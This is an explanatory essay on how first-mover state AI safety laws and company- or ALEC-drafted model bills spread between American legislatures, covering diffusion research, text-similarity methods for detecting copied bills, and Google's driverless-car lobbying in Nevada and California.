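# How first-mover jurisdictions and company-drafted bills shape later AI safety regulation

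## How one state's law becomes a model for others

Policy diffusion occurs when one government's choice of a policy changes the chance that another government adopts it. Among the American states, this often happens when legislators copy the wording of another state's statute, change parts of it and pass the result. The first jurisdiction to enact a law on a subject, called the first mover, can therefore shape rules for people it does not govern, and so can anyone who helped write the law. For artificial intelligence, that may include the companies that the laws regulate.

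California's definition of "catastrophic risk" spread to New York within months. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) covers frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. It defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that such a developer's work on a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. New York then rewrote its own statute, the RAISE Act, around a definition in matching words, which the law firm Wiley quotes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two states also require identical transparency reports and identical safety frameworks, which are published documents explaining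 how a developer assesses and limits severe risks.

The wording shows that New York drew on a later draft of SB 53. In an early version, which a California Assembly committee analyzed, the clause referred to a "large developer" and a "foundation model" and set the threshold at 100 people. A later Assembly analysis has the "frontier" terms and the figure of 50, and New York used those terms. In July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed an Illinois law that *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) traces to the California and New York bills.

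### Why states legislate first

Congress has been slow to pass laws on new technology, and states have passed their own. *Technology Federalism* (Kohler 2025) calls states "regulators of first resort" and cites privacy law as the precedent. California passed its consumer privacy act in 2018, and by early 2025 at least nineteen states had comprehensive privacy laws, most with rules on automated decisions. In 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill that would have put a duty of care on frontier developers, but he defended the state's right to act alone while Congress did nothing.

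A new subject is also easier to legislate on. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff counted more than 150 bills on AI and algorithms that states considered between 2019 and 2022, surveyed state legislators, and followed four debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. AI had no settled coalitions or obvious party line at the time, and legislators of both parties listened to academics. Later, lobbying became more coordinated and the parties drew apart. The survey is weak evidence, with 129 replies to 7,355 invitations, but the case studies support the same conclusion. If Jacobson and colleagues are right, a first mover drafts its law when debate is unusually open, and other states copy it after debate has become much less open.

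Some states regularly adopt new programs before others. In *The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States*, Walker (1969) scored each state by how early it had adopted 88 programs, from highway departments to civil rights laws, on a scale from 0 (always last) to 1 (always first). New York scored highest at 0.656, followed by Massachusetts at 0.629 and California at 0.604. Mississippi scored lowest at 0.298. Large, rich, industrial states generally adopted programs sooner, which fits the idea that spare money and professional staff make it easier to experiment. Even so, Mississippi was the first state with a general sales tax.

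Bills become law in much the same way in every state. A legislator, called the sponsor, introduces the bill but need not have written it. The text may come from a model bill, which is a draft that a company, trade group, advocacy group or official body wrote for use in many legislatures. A company-drafted bill is one for which a company supplied the text or a central part of it, not one that a company only endorsed or amended. After the bill is introduced, a committee holds hearings and amends it, or lets it die. Both chambers then vote on it (Nebraska has only one), and the governor signs or vetoes it.

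Outside text can be added or removed at any of these points. The early committee version of SB 53 required developers to undergo independent audits from 2030, a delay meant to let an auditing industry grow, but the act that Newsom signed does not require audits. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul approved the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature pass amendments bringing it closer to California's law, as the law firm Davis Polk explains. Those amendments replaced much of the text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. So the decisive change was negotiated with the governor's office, not in a public hearing, after both chambers had passed a different bill.

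### Four mechanisms, and how to tell them apart

By 2026, state bills on frontier AI looked similar. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks across bills in California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting in all three enacted laws. This similarity does not prove diffusion, because states with the same problem can reach the same answer separately. For this reason, Gilardi (2016) distinguishes the process of diffusion from convergence, the degree to which policies grow more alike.

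Berry and Berry (1990), in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*, tested whether states follow their neighbors or only resemble them. For the 48 mainland states, they estimated the probability that a state without a lottery would adopt one in each year from 1964, when New Hampshire started the first modern lottery, to 1986. Neighboring lotteries still made adoption more likely after the estimate accounted for a state's budget, income, share of religious fundamentalists and closeness to an election for governor, so resemblance alone did not explain the effect. For a state with average finances in an election year, the estimated chance of adoption rose from 1.3 percent with no lottery next door to 11 percent with four. In the year after an election, four neighboring lotteries raised it only from 0.1 to 2.2 percent, which suggests that neighbors' example had the most effect when politicians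 already had reasons to act.

That still leaves open why neighbors matter. A lottery next door gives lawmakers information about how lotteries work, and it also draws ticket buyers across the border. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, distinguish four explanations. In learning, officials judge that a policy worked elsewhere and adopt it. In competition they act, or hold back, because of what other places' rules will do to their own economy. In imitation they want to resemble the government that acted, whatever the policy does. In coercion a higher government pushes them or blocks them. The difference between learning and imitation is the difference between a child who sees someone burned and avoids the stove, and a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did. (The later consensus that Gilardi reports has only three classes, with imitation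 under the name of emulation and coercion left out.)

To separate the four, Shipan and Volden followed smoking restrictions in the 675 largest American cities from 1975 to 2000 and looked for a distinct trace of each:

- **Learning** should grow with the amount of experience available, so they measured the share of a state's population already living under a local restriction. Ten percentage points more went with 49 percent higher odds that another city would adopt.
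- **Competition** should depend on who is close enough to take the business. They measured the population of cities within ten miles that had no restriction, relative to the city's own. A typical (one standard deviation) increase went with a 33 percent drop in the odds.
- **Imitation** should follow prestige. A city whose nearest bigger neighbor had already acted was three times as likely to act.
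- **Coercion** should appear when the state legislates. An ordinary state law cut the odds of a local one by 26 percent. A law with preemption, the displacement of lower-level law by higher-level law, cut them by 94 percent.

Those figures come from testing each mechanism separately. When the two political scientists put all four into one model, the effect of imitation fell to less than half its former size, because much of what had looked like copying the big city was learning from cities in general. Imitation also faded fastest. With a two-year lag, its effect dropped by nearly another half, while the effects of learning and competition dropped by less than a quarter. Small cities imitated more and feared competition more than large ones did.

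The learning measure has a serious weakness for AI laws because it records only whether lawmakers had the opportunity to learn, not what they learned. Shipan and Volden could defend it because smoking restrictions worked and cities seldom repealed them. Nobody could know whether California's SB 53 would work when New York borrowed from it. The act took effect on January 1, 2026, nearly two weeks after Hochul had agreed to follow it, so New York cannot have learned from its results. At most, New York's lawmakers learned that such a law could pass and that a governor with the AI industry in his state would sign it. Competition is another possible explanation, since a shared rule spares companies the cost of complying with two, and so is imitation of the industry's home state.

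Lawmakers' statements can help a little in explaining why states copy each other's laws. Walker argued that officials with too much information and too little time reason by analogy, looking for another state that has dealt with the same problem and settling for an answer that seems good enough. Two of his examples don't look much like learning from results. Hawaii's legislators repeatedly tried to introduce homesteading, though the islands' circumstances differed greatly from those of the states where it had worked. In Connecticut in the 1950s, both parties' leaders privately opposed primary elections but put them in their platforms because every other state had them and refusal would look like bossism.

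### One strict rule everywhere, or many copies

A law can also have effects outside the jurisdiction that passed it without any other legislature acting. The political scientist David Vogel named the "California effect" in the 1990s after the state's car-emission standards. Carmakers that wanted to sell in California had to build cleaner cars, and a company that has built one has less reason to oppose the same standard elsewhere. Congress also allows other states to adopt California's standards if they copy them exactly. The law professor Anu Bradford later coined the term "Brussels effect" for the European Union's power to set standards for the world. Kohler applies the term to the spread of European-style privacy rules through Asia and the Americas.

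A jurisdiction's rule can spread in two ways. Bradford calls it a de facto effect when a company applies the strictest rule it faces to all its business because running two versions would cost more, and a de jure effect when another government writes the rule into its own law. A frontier developer that publishes a safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 makes it available in practice to readers in Ohio too, although Ohio has passed no such law. But Ohio's attorney general cannot enforce SB 53, and the company may withdraw the benefit if California repeals it. New enforcers are created only when other governments copy the law. Company compliance also affects the politics of copying, because a company that already complies in one state can meet an identical law in the next at little extra cost, while a slightly different law would cost it much more. Showing that the EU's AI Act has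 had either effect requires evidence beyond the size of the EU's market.

Either effect can also make laws more lenient. Walker mentions the lax corporation laws of New Jersey and Delaware and the divorce laws of Nevada, which put pressure on other states to loosen their own.

### Lock-in and the weight of early copies

An early text becomes a template when later bills take their definitions, duties, exemptions and enforcement rules from it. Lock-in goes further, because the template persists even where lawmakers would otherwise choose differently, since departing from it has become hard. The economist W. Brian Arthur explained in the 1980s how this happens with competing technologies. Each person who adopts a technology makes it cheaper or more useful for the next, an effect economists call increasing returns. A small and perhaps accidental early lead can therefore become permanent, even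 for the worse design. The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in 2000 that politics is especially prone to increasing returns, because competition corrects mistakes less reliably than in markets and early winners can use their power to entrench the rules that favor them.

A statute could gather such returns as companies build compliance departments around its definitions, lawyers write guides to it, and courts interpret its terms. Copying it also lets a legislator tell colleagues that it already works in a neighboring state and avoid having to defend every difference. Walker observed that a program which many states have adopted acquires "a momentum of its own". He also saw that a national norm raises poorer states toward it but gives richer ones an excuse to stop there.

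A simple urn model, meant only as an illustration, shows how much the first copies of a law can matter. The urn starts with two balls, one for a weak law and one for a strong law. Each new state draws a ball at random, copies that law, and returns the ball with another of the same kind. The first state is equally likely to copy either law. If it copies the weak one, the urn then holds two weak balls and one strong ball, so the second state copies the weak law with probability 2/3. If that happens, the third state does so with probability 3/4. All three therefore copy the weak law with probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. The same holds for the strong law, so the first three states all copy the same law half the time.

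In this model neither law has a built-in advantage, so the strong law ends with half of the states on average. Individual runs vary widely, because every final count of strong laws from 1 to 49 is equally likely. A split of 45 strong and 5 weak is as likely as 25 of each. If the first three states to copy a law all copy the weak one, the strong law ends with a fifth of the states on average and has about a one in twenty chance of reaching a majority.

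If a lobbyist can decide only one draw and steers the first copying state to the weak law, the strong law's expected final share falls from 50 percent to 33 percent. Steering the twentieth copying state instead lowers it to about 48 percent. On these assumptions, a company with a limited budget should spend it early, on the second state to legislate as well as the first.

Real legislatures can depart from the simple urn model in ways that make lock-in either more or less likely. If states favored the most common text by more than its share, one law would eventually take nearly all the later copies, which is the lock-in Arthur described. The simple urn includes chance, but departing from the leading text never gets harder. States can also weaken lock-in by reading the existing laws before choosing, amending old ones, and improving what they copy, while laws in the urn model never change. Illinois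 started from California's law and changed it. *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) reports that the Illinois act requires yearly independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices.

If the wording of early laws does tend to persist, lawmakers have the most influence early on, when they know the least about the systems they are regulating. The expert report on frontier AI that California published in 2025 recommended early intervention, drawing on the history of the internet, consumer products and energy. According to the National Law Review, the report also acknowledged an "evidence dilemma", because the state would have to govern systems about which there is little scientific evidence.

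### Why a company might ask for a law

Companies sometimes lobby for regulation of themselves, and four motives could explain it. They often occur together.

Legal certainty is the most obvious motive for a company to support a law. A company that expects to be regulated would rather know the rules now and have the same rules in every state. If this is the motive, companies would strongly support uniform text and care less about how strict it is.

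A company may also support a mild bill to block a stricter one. Public health researchers have documented this strategy in the tobacco industry, which backed state smoking laws that preempted local ones, and Shipan and Volden's 94 percent figure suggests it was well chosen. North Carolina gave localities three months before its preemption took effect, and they passed 89 new restrictions in that time, compared with 16 in all the time before. If blocking is the motive, the company's support for the mild bill should appear when a stricter bill is advancing and weaken once that bill is no longer a threat.

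An economist might suspect companies of backing regulation to raise their rivals' costs, since a duty that is cheap for a large company may be ruinous for a small one. This only partly fits the frontier laws. New York's heavier duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same threshold as California's, which spares startups. But a large rival that has neglected safety would still have to spend money to catch up.

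Some executives may believe that the technology is dangerous and that competition will undermine voluntary restraint. If so, their companies would likely accept burdensome duties, including outside checks, and keep supporting a bill after it is strengthened.

A company could endorse a modest law for any of the four motives, so the endorsement alone reveals very little about which one it has. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, much of SB 53 turns into law what the major companies already claim to do, and so levels the playing field. Endorsing such a law asks little of a company, whether it wants certainty, fears a harsher bill or is sincerely worried. How a company responds to the more burdensome clauses is better evidence of its motive.

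### What counts as weak or strong

The labels "weak" and "strong" are useful only if two readers of the same statute would apply them the same way. Five features of a statute's text make this possible.

| Feature | Weaker | Stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Few companies or products; wide exemptions | More companies or products; narrow exemptions |
| Duties | Publish a policy of the company's own design | Meet a standard set in law, or change or withdraw the product |
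| Outside verification | The company's own account | A regulator's inspection or a third-party audit |
| Who can enforce | One public office | Several offices, or individuals through a private right of action |
| Penalties | A low, fixed cap | Fines that grow with the harm or the company's size; court orders |

A third-party audit here is an independent body's check on whether a developer meets its legal duties or follows its own safety framework. A private right of action lets individuals sue over violations. New York's act doesn't include one, and the attorney general enforces it, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

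A law can be stronger in some features and weaker in others, and whether it counts as stronger overall depends on what it is compared with. According to MultiState, the final RAISE Act dropped the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in its earlier drafts and lowered the fines, but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It is therefore weaker than those drafts, though still stronger than New York's previous position, which was to have no such law. Strong text also doesn't guarantee a strong effect. Walker records that Oklahoma's legislature followed other states in creating a civil rights commission, then gave it $2,500 to operate on.

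Any case of copying raises four questions: who wrote the text, who copied it, what they changed, and whether later amendments strengthened or weakened it. In an example from Walker, California passed a "fair trade" law in 1931 that let manufacturers set minimum retail prices. Twenty states copied it word for word or nearly so, and ten of them reproduced two serious typographical errors. After someone noticed the errors, seventeen states instead copied the Arkansas version, which reproduced a model bill by the National Association of Retail Druggists, whose members stood to gain from minimum prices. Such laws lasted until Congress removed their legal basis in 1975.

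The misprints prove copying more conclusively than the matching passages, or text reuse, that software now finds. The Arkansas text proves that a trade group supplied the words. Neither shows that the druggists changed the outcome, because states were already copying California's law before they switched to the corrected model. Showing that would require a stricter or looser draft that lawmakers abandoned after the druggists intervened, or a similar state where the druggists didn't intervene and the law came out differently.

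## The American Legislative Exchange Council and the measurement of copied bills

The druggists who supplied the corrected fair-trade bill represented one trade, but the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) has promoted model bills for many industries since 1973, when conservative activists founded it to bring companies together with state legislators. In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, the political scientist Hertel-Fernandez (2014) put its membership at about 2,000 legislators, or about a third of all state lawmakers. Most of these members were Republicans. Several hundred companies also belonged, each paying between $7,000 and $25,000 a year, while legislators paid $50. Amazon has worked through ALEC. Google and Facebook announced in 2014 that they would stop working with it (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014, *Understaffed state Legislatures can give business the opportunity*).

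Legislators and company representatives draft and vote on each ALEC bill in a task force, and ALEC's board of directors must then approve it. The New York Times, which Hertel-Fernandez cites, found minutes showing that corporate members had sometimes killed drafts that most of the legislators wanted, though ALEC maintains that legislators always have the final say.

ALEC's senior policy director has acknowledged that most of its bills come from outside sources, including companies and attorneys. Companies therefore probably drafted many of ALEC's model bills, but the ALEC name doesn't prove that a company drafted a particular bill. For instance, in July 2025 ALEC's public and private members adopted a model bill against state taxes that unfairly disadvantage AI. According to *Taxing Bias* (2025), by the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, the Alliance, an advocacy group, drafted that bill.

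### Which legislators use ALEC's bills

Hertel-Fernandez argued that companies succeed with model bills largely because they save legislators work. ALEC gives its members finished text, answers their research questions and sends witnesses to their hearings. Gene Whisnant, an Oregon representative, called it "a great resource" for a part-time legislator. His staff was his wife, who worked half-time, and an aide who worked three days a week when the legislature was out of session.

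To test the argument, Hertel-Fernandez combined a leaked ALEC scorecard from 1995, which listed 231 state enactments of its bills, with a survey of state legislators from the same year. The median state had enacted three. His statistical model predicted about 14 enactments in states where legislators spent the smallest share of their time on policy and about two where they spent the largest. States with more conservative governments also enacted more ALEC bills, as did states whose legislatures spent less per member and states whose legislators more often counted business than unions among their strongest supporters.

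He then looked at 1,236 individual legislators in ten states. Those who held no posts as committee chair or vice-chair took a predicted 17 percent of their bills from ALEC, compared with 7 percent for those with three or more such posts. Among the most conservative legislators, the shares were 35 percent and 10 percent.

Committee posts are an indirect measure of experience. Hertel-Fernandez used them because committees have staff and their leaders tend to specialize, but a legislator can serve for many years without leading one. That may explain a conflicting result from the political scientist Mary Kroeger. According to the London School of Economics blog post *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues*, she found that legislators with more experience and resources were more likely to introduce ALEC bills. Both researchers agree about conservatism, but the evidence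 on experience is mixed. Hertel-Fernandez also had only one year of data, from ALEC's own records, though he matched nearly all the listed bills in ten states to real laws.

### The 2019 count

ALEC is only one source of model bills. In 2019, USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published an investigation of model bills from liberal groups, conservative groups and industry. The two newspapers searched nearly a million bills and found at least 10,000 that legislators had copied almost entirely from models over eight years. About one bill in a hundred was therefore a close copy of a model the newspapers knew about. More than 2,100 of the copies became law, and more than 4,000 benefited industry.

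According to the Center for Public Integrity, a dozen reporters gathered more than 2,100 model bills from websites, news coverage and interviews. A program reduced each word to its root, so that "walked" and "walking" both became "walk". It compared a model with a bill only if the two shared a keyword, and then looked for shared strings of six or more words. Each matching pair received a score out of 100, based on the longest shared string and the number of shared strings of at least five and at least ten words. The newspapers counted only bills that scored 80 or more, but estimated that another 10,000 with lower scores were probably copies too.

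The count was also low because many groups never publish their model bills. To find these, the Center for Public Integrity built a separate tool that searched for language the bills shared with each other. It found such language in about 60,000 bills, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *copy paste legislate*. After finding a match, a reporter still has to trace where the language came from.

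Asking a bill's sponsor often doesn't reveal whether it was copied. The journalists interviewed more than 50 sponsors of copied bills, and only half said they knew the text came from a model bill. Five insisted they had written bills whose passages matched a model bill nearly word for word. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania representative, had put his name to 72 copied bills without knowing they were copied, because legislators there recruit co-sponsors with short memos that leave out the bill's text and author.

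### Two measures of similar text

Political scientists have mostly used two other measures, which give a score to any pair of bills and need no list of models.

Cosine similarity compares word counts. A program removes punctuation and common words such as "the", lists all the words that remain in either text, and counts how often each text uses each one. The score is then

cos(A, B) = Σ AᵢBᵢ / (√Σ Aᵢ² × √Σ Bᵢ²)

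where Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the number of times that word i appears in text A and text B. Texts with the same words in the same proportions score 1, and texts with no words in common score 0.

Suppose one bill says "The developer shall notify the deployer" and another says "The deployer shall notify the regulator". (A deployer is a business that uses a developer's AI system.) Apart from "the", the clauses contain five different words: developer, shall, notify, deployer and regulator. In that order, the counts are (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) for the first clause and (0, 1, 1, 1, 1) for the second. Multiplying the counts word by word and adding the results gives 3. The squares of each clause's counts add up to 4, whose square root is 2, so the score is 3 / (2 × 2) = 0.75.

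If the second clause instead reads "The deployer shall notify the developer", the word counts are identical and the score rises to 1, but the duty now falls on a different company. Cosine similarity can't detect this because it ignores word order.

Local alignment takes order into account. Temple Smith and Michael Waterman published the algorithm in 1981 to compare genetic sequences. It sets out the words of one text down the side of a grid and the words of the other along the top. Each cell holds the best score of any matching passage that ends with those two words. With the settings that Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018), in *Text as Policy*, used for state bills, the program fills in a cell by choosing the highest of four numbers:

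- the score diagonally up and to the left, plus 3 if the two words match or minus 2 if they don't
- the score directly above, minus 3 for skipping a word in one text
- the score directly to the left, minus 3 for skipping a word in the other
- zero, which lets a new passage start anywhere

For the two clauses with the reversed duty, the grid looks like this:

| | the | deployer | shall | notify | the | developer |
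|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **the** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **developer** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| **shall** | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| **notify** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| **the** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| **deployer** | 0 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 8 |

The highest number, 10, marks the end of the best-matching passage. Following the diagonal back through 7, 4, 1 and 3 recovers the passage: "the", then a mismatch, then "shall notify the". Two identical clauses would have scored 18. Alignment therefore detects the reversal that cosine similarity missed, and it can also match a copied passage despite a changed number or an inserted word.

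### Testing alignment on 500,000 bills

Linder and colleagues applied alignment to about 500,000 state bills from 2008 to 2015. Aligning every pair would have taken too much computing, so they used a search engine to find the 500 most similar bills for each one and aligned only those. Unrelated bills also share stock phrases, such as "Be it enacted by the Senate", so the researchers lowered the score of any match whose vocabulary resembled that of a random sample of 1,000 other matches. Only about 43,000 of the roughly 225 million pairs scored above 1,000.

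They ran three tests of whether a high score means that two bills propose similar policy. In one, they used tables in which the National Conference of State Legislatures, a nonpartisan body that assists lawmakers, lists bills on the same subject. Pairs of bills that scored above 100 were very likely to appear in the same table. But most pairs from the same table scored lower, so the method missed them. On a scale where a perfect method scores 1 and random guessing 0.06, alignment scored 0.17, only slightly better than cosine similarity at 0.15.

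Another test used pairs of states in which, according to earlier research, one had often followed the other's policies. The total alignment score for these pairs was about 46 percent higher than for other pairs. The last test compared sponsors' ideologies. Ideology made almost no difference to the score for a typical pair of bills, but the highest-scoring pairs disproportionately had sponsors with similar views.

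Based on the tests, a high score is much more reliable than a low one. Two states' AI bills that share long passages almost certainly share some policy, but even without shared passages, one state may have taken the other's idea and had its own lawyers write it up.

### Which legislatures copy more

Hansen, Jansa and Gray (2018), in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, asked whether legislatures with fewer resources copy more from other states. They collected nearly 400 bill texts on 12 policies that spread between 1982 and 2014, including "stand your ground" laws and bans on selling e-cigarettes to minors. For each adopting state, they recorded the highest cosine similarity between its bill text and any earlier adopter's, on a scale from 0 to 100.

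The researchers used a Heckman selection model because a simple comparison of those scores could mislead. A state that never adopted a policy has no text to compare, and the states that did adopt it may differ in ways that also affect copying. The model first estimates how likely each state was to adopt the policy in each year, using factors such as its income, its ideology and whether a neighboring state had already adopted it. It then uses that estimate to correct for these differences when explaining how much text the adopting states copied.

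Less professional legislatures, which have lower pay, shorter sessions and smaller staffs, copied more. The predicted similarity score was about 21 points lower for California, the most professional legislature, than for New Hampshire, the least. On a second index of professionalism, the difference was about 14 points.

The evidence that staff explained the difference is weaker. When Hansen and colleagues included staff spending, session length and pay in the same model, only staff spending had a statistically significant effect. But their data violated one of the model's assumptions, and the effect was no longer significant when they repeated the analysis with a method that didn't require that assumption. Hiring more staff might reduce copying, but these results don't establish that it would.

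*Complexity, resources and text borrowing in state legislatures* (Hansen and Jansa, 2020) covers 18 policies, up from 12 in the earlier study. Legislatures with more resources again rewrote more on average, but for complex policies, those with few resources rewrote the text at about the same rate as better-resourced ones. AI laws are usually complex, with technical definitions and several linked duties, so a legislature with few resources may be less likely to copy one unchanged than the earlier study implied.

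Customizing a copied bill seems worth the effort. Jansa told Route Fifty (2022) about another study, in which copied policies met their goals less well than customized ones but better than no policy at all.

The 2018 study also found that states' laws were more than nine points more similar to each other when a group had circulated a model bill. One of these models came from Reynolds American, a tobacco company that the law would regulate. Its model would ban selling e-cigarettes to minors, and 42 states passed such bans between 2009 and 2014. The data don't show that Reynolds caused this spread, because they record only that its model existed, and many legislators would have wanted to keep e-cigarettes from children anyway.

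### What a match leaves open

A similarity score is the same in both directions, so it can't show which text came first. Dates help, but two states may both have copied a third text. Stramp (2014), in *Understanding State Lawmaking*, used text alignment to find a provision on moving legal guardianship between states that had appeared in more than a dozen legislatures. Nothing in the text explained why so many had considered it. Stramp searched online and found that it was written by the Uniform Law Commission, which has members from every state and drafts nonpartisan model laws.

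Copied mistakes can reveal a bill's source more clearly, as the misprints in the fair-trade laws did. Hansen and colleagues mention a bill that Missouri's governor vetoed because it cited the wrong federal statute, an error legislators had copied from an ALEC model.

The newspapers' program would miss a copied bill that had been reworded well enough to hide its source. Tommy Thompson, a former governor of Wisconsin, recalled that as a legislator he would bring ideas home from ALEC meetings, "disguise them a little bit" and declare them his own.

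A bill can also score high and still differ from the original in an important way. Oklahoma's 2011 "stand your ground" law scored 88 out of 100 against Florida's original, but it extended the right to use deadly force to people at work. In an AI law, changing one number in the definition of a covered company could exempt most of the industry while barely affecting the score.

Whether a law would have passed without the model bill is the hardest thing to establish. Hertel-Fernandez acknowledged that his figures couldn't answer this, since conservative legislators with little time might have passed similar laws without ALEC. Interviews and documents sometimes provide better evidence. "Right to Try" laws let terminally ill patients seek drugs that regulators haven't fully approved. The Center for Public Integrity's investigation traced them to the Goldwater Institute, a conservative group in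 Arizona, and to Cancer Treatment Centers of America, a for-profit chain that wanted access to experimental drugs. The chain had approached Goldwater for help, and its consultant thought of the name. When journalists asked, Goldwater couldn't produce any patients whom the government had supposedly blocked.

Forty-one states and Congress passed versions of Right to Try. There was little sign of demand from patients, so the laws seem unlikely to have spread so far without their sponsors. They changed little in practice, because patients could already get experimental drugs through a federal program dating from the 1970s. A company can get its bill copied almost everywhere even if the bill does little about the problem it describes.

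### Copying among AI bills

In *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, a 2025 dissertation at Georgia Tech, Kim compared the texts of more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025. Bills in different states often used similar rhetoric, but few reused text from another state's earlier session. Many of the similar pairs were bills from the same state, where legislators had reintroduced a failed bill in a later session or filed duplicates in the same one. Kim concluded that similarity often reflected legislative routine and political signaling more than direct diffusion.

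This finding covers AI bills in general, most of which never become law. It is compatible with close copying in a few important cases, such as New York's use of California's definition of catastrophic risk. It also means that a count of similar AI bills will exaggerate diffusion unless the researcher removes pairs from the same state, as Linder and colleagues did.

Politics also affects which AI bills pass. Kim found that a bill was more likely to pass if its sponsor was politically aligned with both the legislature and the governor, and if it had more co-sponsors. Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues studied the laws that states adopted from 2018 to 2022 in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*. States were more likely to adopt AI laws when Democrats controlled the government and less likely when unemployment or inflation was rising. The researchers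 suspect that lawmakers didn't want to seem inattentive to jobs. Democrats and liberals were also more likely to vote for bills that protected consumers from AI, but votes on bills to promote the industry didn't split clearly by party. A consumer-protection template may therefore spread mainly among Democratic states, however well a company or advocacy group has drafted it.

Neither study tested whether companies had written the bills. Doing so requires comparing bills with a known company draft, as the ACLU (2026) did with a draft from the software company Workday.

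ALEC's *Communications and Technology* page lists four AI model bills that the group adopted over two years, beginning with the *Model State Artificial Intelligence Act* in 2024. That act would create a state office to look for rules that hold back AI and for gaps in existing law. The state would inventory the AI that its agencies use and the regulations that already apply to AI. A "learning laboratory" would study particular uses of AI and could grant temporary relief from regulation.

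The act is weak because it places its main duties on state agencies and gives companies relief. It does leave room for stronger rules later. The R Street Institute's *A Sensible Approach to State AI Policy* points out that the office could propose new policies where it found gaps.

ALEC's (2026) guide for state lawmakers includes a second proposal, the Right to Compute Act. It would limit the restrictions that states can place on computing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026). A state's right-to-compute law would count as a copy of this model only if its legislators had taken the text from ALEC, rather than ALEC having taken it from them.

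That order matters because ALEC's first model bill on AI followed a state's lead. ALEC Action (2025) wrote in a letter that a framework Utah put into effect in 2024 inspired ALEC's model act of the same year. So Utah was the first mover, and ALEC turned its approach into a model for other states. A program that ignored dates could easily report that Utah had copied ALEC. ALEC Action then used Utah's approach to argue against stricter regulation in Virginia. Its letter opposed HB 2094, a Virginia bill it considered too burdensome for new companies, and offered legislators there the ALEC model as an alternative.

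## Driverless-car laws from Nevada in 2011 to today

Google won a driverless-car law in Nevada in 2011, and the sponsor of a California bill then used that law to persuade his colleagues. ALEC later also used one state's technology law as an argument in another.

Google's lobbying campaign began at a Las Vegas trade show in January 2011, when David Goldwater, a Nevada legislator turned lobbyist, met a leader of the company's driverless-car project, according to *How Google got states to legalize driverless cars* (Associated Press, 2014). Goldwater suggested starting in Nevada, where the legislature liked to regulate lightly, before trying California, and Google hired him. The project's team believed that driverless cars were almost certainly illegal, although it had already run early versions for more than 100,000 miles in California with a safety driver at the wheel. Google also feared that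 lawmakers could set the technology back by years if they first acted after a bad accident.

Some legal scholars thought driverless cars were already legal. Calo, in *Nevada Governor Signs Driverless Car Bill Into Law*, knew of no law that prohibited them. Smith (2012), in *How an (Autonomous Driving) Bill Becomes Law*, linked to his own paper, *Automated Vehicles Are Probably Legal in the United States*. If they were right, Google needed legal certainty more than permission, and it wanted the rules settled before an accident.

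Nevada's governor and other officials took test rides and were enthusiastic afterward. The bill, AB 511, moved too fast for carmakers to influence it and passed 36–6 in the Assembly and 20–1 in the Senate. It left most decisions to Nevada's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), requiring it to write regulations allowing driverless cars on the highways, set safety and performance standards, and choose areas for testing. It also called for a special endorsement on the driver's license (Stinnesbeck, 2017, *Research Brief on Autonomous Vehicles*).

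The DMV's staff had several months to write rules for a technology they didn't know. Its director, Bruce Breslow, had been fascinated by driverless cars since the 1964 World's Fair, and he shelved other projects to pay for the work. David Estrada, a lawyer for Google, traveled from San Francisco to the drafting meetings. Breslow later credited Estrada's suggestions with making the regulations far shorter and less onerous. Smith, who attended one session, told the Associated Press that it "wasn't always clear who was leading." He saw Google, rather than the DMV, respond to the car industry's suggestions.

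Google's influence on the regulations is therefore better documented than its influence on the statute. The company campaigned for AB 511, but that doesn't make it a company-drafted bill. Breslow, the official in charge of the regulations, said that Google changed the outcome, which comparing texts could not have revealed. But he was an enthusiast recalling his own project, so his account is weaker evidence than an abandoned draft of the regulations would be.

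A separate Nevada bill in 2011 exempted people in self-driving cars from the state's texting ban. It treated them as not operating a car "driven autonomously through the use of artificial-intelligence software" if the law authorized such driving. A failed 2017 Arizona bill proposed an exception in almost the same words, as summarized in NCHRP's *Legal Landscape*, a review of state laws up to June 2018. Arizona's legislators probably took the wording from Nevada or from another state that had copied it.

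### From Nevada to California

In January 2012, Google met Alex Padilla, a California state senator with an engineering degree, who agreed to sponsor a bill. Padilla said that Nevada's law helped him convince colleagues of the need to act, since nobody in California's government wanted a flagship company to move jobs elsewhere. He was appealing to competition between the states. Nevada had only just opened its roads to testing, so California had hardly any results to learn from.

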